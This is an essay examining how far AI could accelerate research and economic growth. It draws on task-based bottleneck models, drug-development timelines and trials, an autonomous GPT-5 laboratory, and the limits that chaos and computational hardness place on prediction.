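The estimate covers a wide range of fields, but it is based on differences between people rather than machines. Jones notes this and holds that the same principles apply. They may, but a weak co-author can damage a paper in ways that a slow step does not, for instance by making an error that the others miss. The gap between a strong and a weak colleague is also far smaller than a hundredfold improvement in a machine, so the critics' objection to the economy-wide estimates applies here too.

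One study does use variation in machines, but its two estimates conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ between computing power and research staff at AI companies. When they counted raw computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, which would mean no bottleneck. When they counted experiments at the scale of the latest models, it was −0.10. An elasticity below zero makes no sense in this kind of model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions.

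The gap between the two estimates comes from how the companies grew. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a smaller share of their budgets on staff, which looks like substitution. But they were also training ever larger models, so a full-scale experiment needed more and more computing power. The first estimate is more suitable if small experiments teach researchers most of what they need, and the second if ideas have to be tested at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also warn that companies choose staff and computing power together, which can bias both estimates.

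Modellers have had to pick a value anyway. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61 for the tasks of AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from a simulation of AI and economic growth by the research group Epoch AI. Simulations of that kind rely on estimates for capital and labour in whole economies rather than in laboratories.

Jones also argues, less formally, that if good tools for important tasks were enough, economics and astronomy should have advanced much faster. Economists run regressions in seconds that would take a lifetime by hand, and telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight by an almost infinite factor. It's a fair point about the size of the effect, though he grants that nobody knows how to measure the rate of progress in economics. As with computing in the wider economy, changes in the tasks themselves could also be part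 of the explanation. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, describes such a change in particle physics. Computers transformed key parts of the work, yet people still do a high share of the important tasks, and new tools can create new tasks for people.

Jones suggests that designers of AI benchmarks could collect better data by breaking a real research project into its tasks, comparing people and machines on each one, and then varying the inputs to see how the result changes. PaperBench, a test from 2025, does part of this. It divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, of which the best system at the time completed 21%. In an online seminar for the San Francisco Fed (*Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), Jones also warned against the usual practice of scoring such tests by the share of right answers, because a rocket with 2% of its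 parts broken does not fly. When σ is low, a useful score should be much closer to the worst result than to the average.

Information on budgets would help as much as information on tasks, because s is the only other number needed to calculate the gain from better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists how AI companies divide their research spending among people, data and different uses of computing power as one of the most useful facts those companies could publish.

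### From faster research to a faster economy

Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in research. Progress in each field is limited first by the bottlenecks within that field. Different fields then produce different things, such as better solar cells, drugs or spacecraft, and because people need many of these together, the slowest fields limit how much the whole economy gains.

A rough calculation shows how strong the second stage can be. Suppose that technology everywhere improves by 1.8% a year, and that AI then raises the rate to 18% in sectors that make up half of all spending. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution σ between the two halves of the economy is 0.5, and that workers can move freely between them. Output per worker grows by almost 10% a year at first, but the Baumol effect then slows growth to about 4.5% after 20 years and about 2% after 50. Output per worker approaches,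 but never exceeds, four times the level it would have reached without AI.

Health works similarly, since a person needs a working heart, lungs and brain. A cure for cancer would leave heart disease, dementia and diabetes, so a large gain in lifespan needs faster progress against many diseases at once.

The table also shows only the initial speed-ups. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, as Jones believes the evidence shows for economic growth and computer chips, a burst of better AI raises the growth rate more at the start than later.

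Faster research can also change what firms choose to work on. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) put a task model like Jones's into a market of competing firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but lead to more radical inventions. AI makes these combinations easier, but it also helps every rival, so each invention earns a profit for a shorter time before another displaces it. As the automation share rises, firms may at first aim for more radical inventions and then, past a certain point, switch to safer ones. Growth can still rise because inventions come more often, but it can also slow down if each invention improves too little on the last.

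This theoretical result holds only under certain conditions. Bazzichi and colleagues connect it with Hao and others' study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. The threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect, since productive scientists may also be the most eager to try new tools.

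Modest speed-ups still matter. A factor of 1.44 would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. Jones calculates that after 150 years at that rate, living standards would be around 50 times as high as today. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as high. He calls this "economically meaningful" AI. It requires far less than a tenfold acceleration, but the faster pace would have to last and reach most of the economy.

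### Whether greater intelligence widens the automation share

Jones varies M, the quality of AI, and γ, the share of tasks it does, independently. The value of superintelligence depends on whether the two are connected. If more intelligence raises only M, the gains come from moving along a single row of the table, and they are small unless AI already does most of the work. If it raises both, the gains come from moving diagonally towards the bottom right.

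In a footnote, Jones sketches a version in which the quality of AI and the share of tasks it does are linked. Machines have some level of productivity at every task, possibly zero, and γ is the share of tasks at which they are productive enough to be worth using. A general improvement in AI therefore raises γ.

How much this matters depends on how far machines fall short at the tasks people still do, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of those tasks need up to a tenfold improvement before machines are worth using, another quarter need between tenfold and a hundredfold, and so on up to ten thousandfold, with the tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the bottlenecks are just as strong as before and the other numbers from the table stay the same, a tenfold improvement in all machines speeds up research 2.0 times, compared with 1.7 times when the share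 of automated tasks is fixed. A hundredfold improvement gives 4.0 instead of 2.0, and a ten-thousandfold one gives about 47 instead of 2.2. The step from tenfold to a hundredfold now doubles the pace of research, whereas with a fixed share it added 22%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research with a single level of technology that determines both how much work AI does per unit of computing power and what share of the tasks it can do. To estimate that share, the paper uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper combines it with how long people took on the 96 tasks in METR's tests and finds that AI takes over about 60% of the work that people still do each time the horizon doubles. Its range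 for the underlying parameter corresponds to between 30% and 73%.

At either end of that range, the automation share would rise quickly with intelligence. But the estimate assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for a machine, and that the pattern in METR's tests continues to tasks much longer than those tested. It also covers only software and research tasks done on a computer. A mouse study takes months for reasons unrelated to thinking time, so a longer time horizon does not shorten it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the computing power that AI companies need for experiments.

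Records of which tasks people do and which AI does would be better than an inference from task lengths. Anthropic has sorted its own research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each is automated, but it has published only the totals.

It is also somewhat unclear whether a given improvement makes AI more productive at tasks it already does (M) or increases the share of tasks it can do (γ). Standard models of research add up all effort in one unit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models tasks separately, partly to avoid this implausible result, but it still adds up effort in one unit within each task. M rises by the same amount whether a machine does a task ten times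 better or equally well at a tenth of the cost, so at any task that capable AI can already do, enough cheap copies of it are as good as a superintelligence. In such a model, any advantage superintelligence has over cheap copies must come through γ, from doing tasks that no number of lesser machines could do.

Some of those tasks clearly require intelligence, such as choosing which question to ask or finding the right theory for a strange result. AI may improve at some of them and not at others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the case in which systems advance rapidly at specific kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, so the tasks they haven't improved at limit overall progress.

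Other tasks, such as pipetting, are physical, and a program on a server can't do them however intelligent it is. A very intelligent system might still design a robot that can, or predict the outcome of an experiment so well that nobody needs to run it. The robot would raise γ, while the prediction would remove a task from the list, which is fixed in Jones's model.

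## Experiments, data and clinical trials

Much of research consists of waiting, as in drug development. The steps must be done in sequence, since no regulator lets a company give patients an untested molecule. Their durations therefore add up, like the times spent on each stretch of road in the earlier journey example.

### One drug from target to trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that stiffens the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. People in the industry often consider it the leading AI-designed drug candidate, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice. Drug developers begin by choosing a target, a molecule in the body that a drug could usefully act on. Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, used software to identify TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation, and then used generative AI to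 design a molecule that blocks it.

*AI Meets IPF*, by Insilico's researchers, reports that the company now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth testing in people, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. The comparison is Insilico's own, and the 13 months is an average across its projects, so rentosertib may have taken more or less time.

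Safety tests in cells and animals come next, and then three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces rough figures for these from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | Question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
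| 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates imply that only 6% to 7% of drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports rentosertib's phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* (2025). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential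 in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about equally common in every group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends life.

A phase 3 trial has to settle that. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites the trial registry, which lists 320 patients, a registration date of 7 July 2026 and an estimated start on 30 August. Each patient will take part for 52 weeks. Even if all 320 started on the first day, the full results could not arrive before the end of August 2027, regardless of how intelligent the people or machines analysing them were.

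### How much of the calendar is thinking

IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development in 2025 at 10 years. IQVIA, which sells data and services to drug companies, names slow enrolment, long trials and the intervals between trials as the main causes of delay. The longest durations in the FDA's ranges for each trial phase add up to only about six and a half years, so at least three and a half years of the median must come from other things, such as repeat trials, regulatory review and waiting for the next trial to begin.

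These figures allow a rough time budget for a successful drug. The year for animal tests is an assumption. The other entries use a typical length for the design stage, the upper ends of the FDA's ranges, and the remainder of IQVIA's ten years.

| Step | Years | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 | Thinking, plus making compounds and testing them on cells |
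| Safety tests in animals | 1 | Waiting on animals |
| Phase 1 | 0.5 | Waiting on volunteers |
| Phase 2 | 2 | Waiting on patients |
| Phase 3 | 4 | Waiting on patients |
| Gaps, repeat trials and regulatory review | 3.5 | Mostly administration, with some planning and analysis |
| Total | 14 | |

The total agrees with Aitken (2024), who found that the time from first patent filing or first human subject to launch has fluctuated between 11 and 16 years.

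If thinking took no time and the whole design stage counted as thinking, 11 of the 14 years would remain, or 79%. Counting half of the gaps as thinking too would still leave more than nine years. If machines also eliminated the other half of the gaps, which is administration, there would still be seven and a half years of waiting on animals and patients.

Very little in this budget depends on how intelligent the machine is. An AI that did the three years of design work ten times faster would save 2.7 years, and one that did it a hundred times faster would save 2.97 years, about three months more. Matching Insilico's 13 months would already save nearly two of the three years.

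So far the spread of AI has not shortened drug development as a whole. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, writes that development timelines grew in 2025 to match their longest point of the past decade. The IQVIA Institute found that the intervals between trials had lengthened by three months. For Insilico's drug rentosertib, about a year passed between the publication of phase 2a results and the registration of phase 3, almost as long as Insilico says it needs to design a drug.

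### More drugs through the same trials

Even if each drug takes 14 years to develop, companies can increase the number that arrive each year by running more projects at once and starting with better candidates. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, from 33% to 66%, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many approvals, though each would take as long as before.

Higher success rates would also save money. PharmaVoice cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* calculates that a company would save $383 million per approval by raising its phase 2 success rate from the median to the top quarter of the industry. A poor success rate can add $821 million.

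AI-designed drugs seem to pass phase 1 more often. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of them succeeded, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. The advantage is smaller against the FDA's figure of 70%, since a success rate of 85% would then bring only about a fifth more drugs into phase 2. PharmaVoice warns that the advantage may not last beyond phase 1.

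ProMarket's explanation is that a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological theory behind it is wrong, and AI has largely solved the first problem but made very little progress on the second. Phase 1 mainly exposes bad molecules, such as toxic or poorly absorbed ones, while Phase 2 exposes wrong theories of the disease.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, fits this account well. It blocks the protein TYK2, as Bristol Myers Squibb's older drug Sotyktu does, so its designers could rely on biology that others had worked out. In two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients saw their psoriasis improve by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026). Takeda, which bought the drug for $4 billion, then tested it directly against Sotyktu, and zasocitinib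 performed better (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is debatable. Nimbus discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. No drug with that label had full FDA approval by October 2026. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in early 2027.

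The record is worse where the biology was less certain. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its lead programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit failed to hold up. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past phase 1. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that Recursion had aimed for 100 clinical-stage candidates in its first ten years and had four. Recursion has since reported that another drug reduced precancerous growths in the bowel by a median of 43% over three months. In that case, AI supplied the biological idea by suggesting a new use for a molecule that people had already made, which Recursion then licensed from Takeda.

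There is some evidence of a benefit across the industry. The IQVIA Institute's report for 2026 found higher success rates for AI-enabled programmes among smaller, newer drug companies. This is promising, but the companies were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they may also pick different diseases or have better scientists.

IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) gives an industry-wide index that combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials. The index rose from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024, but it had consistently exceeded 15 until 2019. The IQVIA Institute's own summary of the 2026 report describes the improvement as not sustained, while Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reads the same report as showing a further gain in 2025.

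### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei expects far more than this. He predicts that powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei's argument starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that biologists make about one a year and that together these account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes, the gene editor CRISPR, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it.

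He then argues that talent limits their number. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came out of small, poorly funded projects. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often.

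The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s researchers had only noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. It took them until 2007 to show that these help bacteria fight off viruses, and by 2012 they had shown how to program the system to cut chosen DNA. A cleverer scientist might have skipped some of the experiments in between, but researchers spent much of the 25 years finding out what the sequences were for. Only the last five years or so look like a delay in seeing the application.

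Some of the forecast's details also go beyond compressing the present trend. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At that pace, the rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years.

Amodei estimates a tenfold speed-up and doubts a hundredfold one, because getting a century of progress in a single year would require many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Researchers also have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what nobody could work out by logic. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which could also mean a hundredfold speed-up.

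The two positions are consistent if progress involves a fixed delay. Suppose the time needed is L + W/k, where L is the irreducible latency, W is the progress measured in ordinary years, and k is how much faster the rest of the work goes. With L at 5 years and k at 200, a century of progress takes five and a half years and a millennium takes ten, but no progress arrives within the first year. Doubling k would make the century of progress arrive only three months sooner. In this example, a smarter machine is worth much more only if it can reduce L.

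### Strong drugs and short trials

Clinical trials are a large part of L. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well is easier to test and can qualify for accelerated approval.

The statistics support him on benefits. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with half the effect needs four times as many patients. For a drug as effective as zasocitinib was in the better of its two trials, a trial with about 15 patients on the drug and 15 on placebo would have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit.

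To be 95% confident that a harmful side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it once, however effective the drug is. Some side effects also appear only after months or years of use. Regulators can reasonably accept more uncertainty about side effects when a drug treats a fatal disease that has no other treatment, but they probably will not for psoriasis or for a drug that healthy people would take against ageing.

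Amodei's main example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. By his count, regulators approved them in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. The December 2020 decisions were emergency authorisations, and the FDA's first full approval came in August 2021. This was still extraordinarily fast. The vaccines also show that a treatment with a large effect can need a large trial. Pfizer's vaccine worked very well, but the company enrolled more than 40,000 people because only a small fraction of them would catch the virus within a few months.

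Finishing in two months would have required different rules as well as faster work. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, which would have left little time for enough people to become infected. Regulators would have had to accept an immune response as proof of protection, or let doctors infect volunteers deliberately. Either might have been justified in a pandemic, but greater intelligence alone can't settle how much risk to accept. Amodei suggests that AI could help to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. IQVIA reports that regulators are already trying to shorten their reviews, but review is only part of the last row of the time budget.

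Amodei's forecast relies on a new drug taking about a year from start to finish, with a few rounds of trial and error. At today's median of ten years for clinical development, a century allows ten successive generations of drugs, each building on the results of the last. At one year per generation, all ten would just fit into ten years, the slower end of his forecast. But rentosertib's phase 3 trial alone will observe each patient for a year. Results for drugs against ageing take even longer. Amodei notes that people might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

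### Critics on both sides

Many biologists have long doubted that AI can do much for their field. Amodei reports their usual objection, that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or make bad data good. He answers that they are picturing a tool for data analysis, while he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things. This is a good answer to the objection about data, but a virtual biologist would still have to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

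People who study clinical trials tend to put the constraint elsewhere. ProMarket argues that AI has made the cheap part of drug development cheaper but not the expensive part, where the science is hardest. Applied Clinical Trials blames the way companies organise and staff their trials more than any lack of scientific ability or technology. More intelligence might help a great deal if nobody understands the disease, but if trials are slow because hospitals recruit patients slowly, a capable AI that handles the paperwork may be almost as useful as a superintelligence.

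Other critics, commenting online on Amodei's essay, think he is too cautious. They point out that he describes machines somewhat smarter than the best humans but gives little reason why progress would stop there for 5 to 10 years. They also argue that no one can be confident the delays he lists can't be shortened, because AI could put more intellectual work into each one than civilisation has put into any subject so far. If new tools drive progress in biology, they add, they should do so in other fields too, and better robots or molecular machinery could then speed up the experiments themselves.

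The critics are right that nobody has shown L to be fixed. Much of the time budget goes to administration, recruitment and gaps, which no law of nature requires. Amodei's forecast also partly reflects social limits, because he thinks the pace he describes is close to the most society can absorb. But the critics have shown only that shorter delays are possible. If a trial has to follow patients for 52 weeks, robots that work ten times faster won't shorten that period.

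To shorten the wait, researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome, such as a blood test that shows after a month whether a lung drug will work over a year. They would first have to check the measurement against what happens to patients. Old records may be enough for this check if the drug is of an existing type, but a treatment that works in a completely new way would probably need at least one long trial. Simulations accurate enough to replace the trial would eliminate the wait.

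### An autonomous laboratory

The most direct attempt to use AI to shorten the wait for experimental results has been in laboratory work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks. They used it for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals without growing living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

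The system tested tens of thousands of mixtures in six rounds over six months (the paper reports 29,527 for the six rounds and 36,000 in total). The cost of making a standard fluorescent test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the best published result of $698. The winning mixture yielded 27% more protein per litre and cost about 23% less to make.

It is hard to say how much of this GPT-5 contributed. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. They had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract themselves. The study does not compare GPT-5 with a human team or an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it saw that paper, which is some evidence of real insight.

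The result may also be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the gains apply to one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve protocols. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six were made in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel, though a more sensitive test detected nine.

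Most reactions took 20 hours, so the six rounds would have taken five days, or about 3% of the six months, if all the mixtures in each round could have run at once. The rest of the time went on preparing and loading materials, queuing for machines, fixing problems with the liquids, ordering new ingredients and other work around the reactions. The team was already getting faster, and finished the last three rounds in only two months. In this kind of experiment, the time that cannot be cut is short, and better organisation and more robots could speed up the process a great deal. This supports the critics who think Amodei is too cautious.

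Smith and colleagues also observe that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, now make up most of the cost of such a laboratory. Once thinking and pipetting are cheap, the chemicals become the bottleneck, which is one reason to look for cheaper mixtures.

Like Insilico's software, the autonomous laboratory sped up one early part of drug development. Cheaper proteins help researchers test more designs before a drug reaches animals or patients, but don't shorten the later trials. A fluorescent protein also glows within a day if the mixture works, whereas each round of a study of ageing mice would take months or years.

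## How far reasoning can replace experiments

Robots and better planning can shorten the work around an experiment, but they can't make a mouse age faster. Researchers can still avoid that wait if they need fewer experiments, and some writers expect a superintelligence to need very few.

### The argument from data efficiency

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest version of this claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an argument in the middle. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people see stars flicker once a second in a pattern aimed at them. The flickers encode a picture of another world. The picture contains about four million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive, and a new one follows every ten years. The first picture leaves people with two main theories of that world's physics. The second eliminates one of them, and by the fifth they can predict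 almost exactly what the picture will show.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory. He accepts that data can teach only so much, since one more bit (the answer to a yes-or-no question) can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he warns against assuming that this limit is anywhere near human performance.

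No intellect could tell from webcam footage of a falling apple whether Newton's theory or general relativity was right. At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre for an apple that falls one metre, while one pixel of a webcam covers perhaps a millimetre. Simplicity would favour Newton, because his law takes far fewer symbols to write down and is much easier to compute, a point raised in the debate over the blogger titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. A superintelligence might think of Einstein's theory very early, but it would need other data before it had reason to believe it.

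The story's humans also rely on more than intelligence. The whole planet thinks about each picture for ten years, though enough copies of a capable AI could do as much thinking. The humans later read the aliens' physics papers and get an alien to mix chemicals for them, so they still depend on the aliens' experiments and equipment.

### Three ways to save an experiment

A better reasoner can draw more from existing data, choose better experiments, or simulate them. In 1915, Einstein used existing data to show that general relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859. His theory also helped astronomers choose what to observe next, because it implied that the Sun bends passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggests. They tested this with a few photographs of the 1919 eclipse.

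Existing data help only if they bear on the question. Medical records can't directly reveal the side effects of a molecule that nobody has taken, though records on similar molecules may give some warning.

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills cells and a chemist wants to know which. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer chemist can cut that fiftyfold by giving each compound a different ten-digit binary number and mixing ten pools, the first containing every compound with a 1 in the first place, the second every compound with a 1 in the second place, and so on. Ten tests, all run on the same day, then identify the compound. Even unlimited intelligence could not guarantee an answer with fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers distinguish only 512 possibilities.

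That limit applies to yes-or-no tests. A gene sequencer returns billions of bits in one run, so inventing a more informative measurement can still reduce the number of experiments. This is partly why Amodei emphasizes new tools in biology so much.

Simulation can replace an experiment entirely if researchers have the right equations, a sufficiently accurate measurement of the starting state, and enough computing power. In chaotic systems, measuring the starting state accurately enough can be impossible, and some calculations are too large for any computer.

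### Pinball and the weather

Amodei's list of limits includes chaos because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so each extra step of prediction requires multiplying the precision by a fixed factor. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates this for a ball bouncing between the three round bumpers at the top of a pinball table. He leaves out friction, the slope of the table and the springs in the bumpers, all of which would make prediction harder.

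Suppose the ball is off course by a small distance d when it reaches a bumper of radius R. It hits a point where the surface is tilted by an angle of at least d/R relative to the intended point. Reflection doubles the angle, so the ball's direction is wrong by at least 2d/R. After crossing a gap of length L to the next bumper, the ball is off course by at least (2L/R) × d. With a gap of 5 cm and a radius of 2 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

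An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next bumper. With an aim accurate to a millimetre, the error would grow that large after two bounces, and with an aim accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, after seven. Aiming ten thousand times more accurately than that, to the width of an atom, gains only five more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than people can after eight bounces, by designing better cameras or a more precise table, but it would soon reach the same limit.

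The atmosphere behaves similarly over days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors limit detailed weather forecasts to a couple of weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2019 with much better models, and estimated that measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Forecasts are now useful for about ten days, and that range has grown by roughly a day per decade.

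Machine learning has so far made weather forecasts somewhat more accurate and greatly reduced the computing they need, but it hasn't let them reach much further ahead. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on about 40 years of past weather. In 2023 it reported that GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

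There is some evidence that two weeks is too low a limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to search for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020, and the resulting forecasts had some skill beyond 30 days. However, they chose those conditions using the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do. Selz and Craig (2023) also found that a similar model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The exact limit is uncertain, but there is little doubt that one exists.

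Heninger's companion essay for AI Impacts, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, concludes that proving a system is chaotic also proves diminishing returns to intelligence. He adds that people can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system. For example, nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

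### Problems too large to compute

Some questions have an exact answer that would take too long to calculate. A hundred yes-or-no choices allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time.

This limit is weaker than chaos, because somebody may find a method that avoids checking every combination. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time such methods can save. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It holds that the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Hundreds of papers had used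 it to argue that other problems were hard too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

The practical gain may be small. The new method's exponent is n times a factor that shrinks so slowly that it barely changes between a thousand variables and a million. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would need much more research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. Computer scientists still don't know whether every problem with easily checked answers has a fast solution (the P versus NP question).

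People can often manage without the exact answer. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Within three months, researchers had shown that no other route could be more than 0.01% shorter. In May 2004, after using the equivalent of 85 years on one computer, they proved that his route was the shortest. Since he had already found the shortest route, neither the proof nor a smarter planner could have shortened a traveller's trip.

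### How close people are to the limit

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that can only become so round because he defines it as a kind of efficiency. His earlier work defined it as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, and in posts that Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times, Chollet calls it a conversion ratio with an upper bound. An engine that converts half its fuel's energy into motion can at most double its efficiency, and on Chollet's view a mind is limited in the same way. He thinks that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines will also have more speed and memory, but that people can get most of those advantages from notebooks, computers and other tools.

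Yudkowsky also believes in a bound, so the two disagree about how far below it people are. That distance surely differs between tasks. The chemist with ten pools has already reached the bound, while chess programs have shown that even world champions were far below it.

Smith suggests that people may also be far from it wherever nature follows what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another but orderly enough for a machine to use. His main example is human language. Linguists never found simple laws that would let a computer talk like a person, but language models learned to do so from huge amounts of text. A large team of clever people might not help, because they would have to break the pattern into pieces small enough to explain to each other. Smith suggests that turbulence and economics might also follow cloud laws, though nobody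 yet knows whether they do.

### When control can replace prediction

Critics of the chaos argument think it proves too much. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same argument, with "humans" in place of "superintelligence", would show that people can't make plans either. Heninger's own example suggests how people manage to plan despite chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps the ball out of the part of the table where they can't predict its path.

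A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* recommends asking a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which steers towards a predictable win even though its individual moves surprise people.

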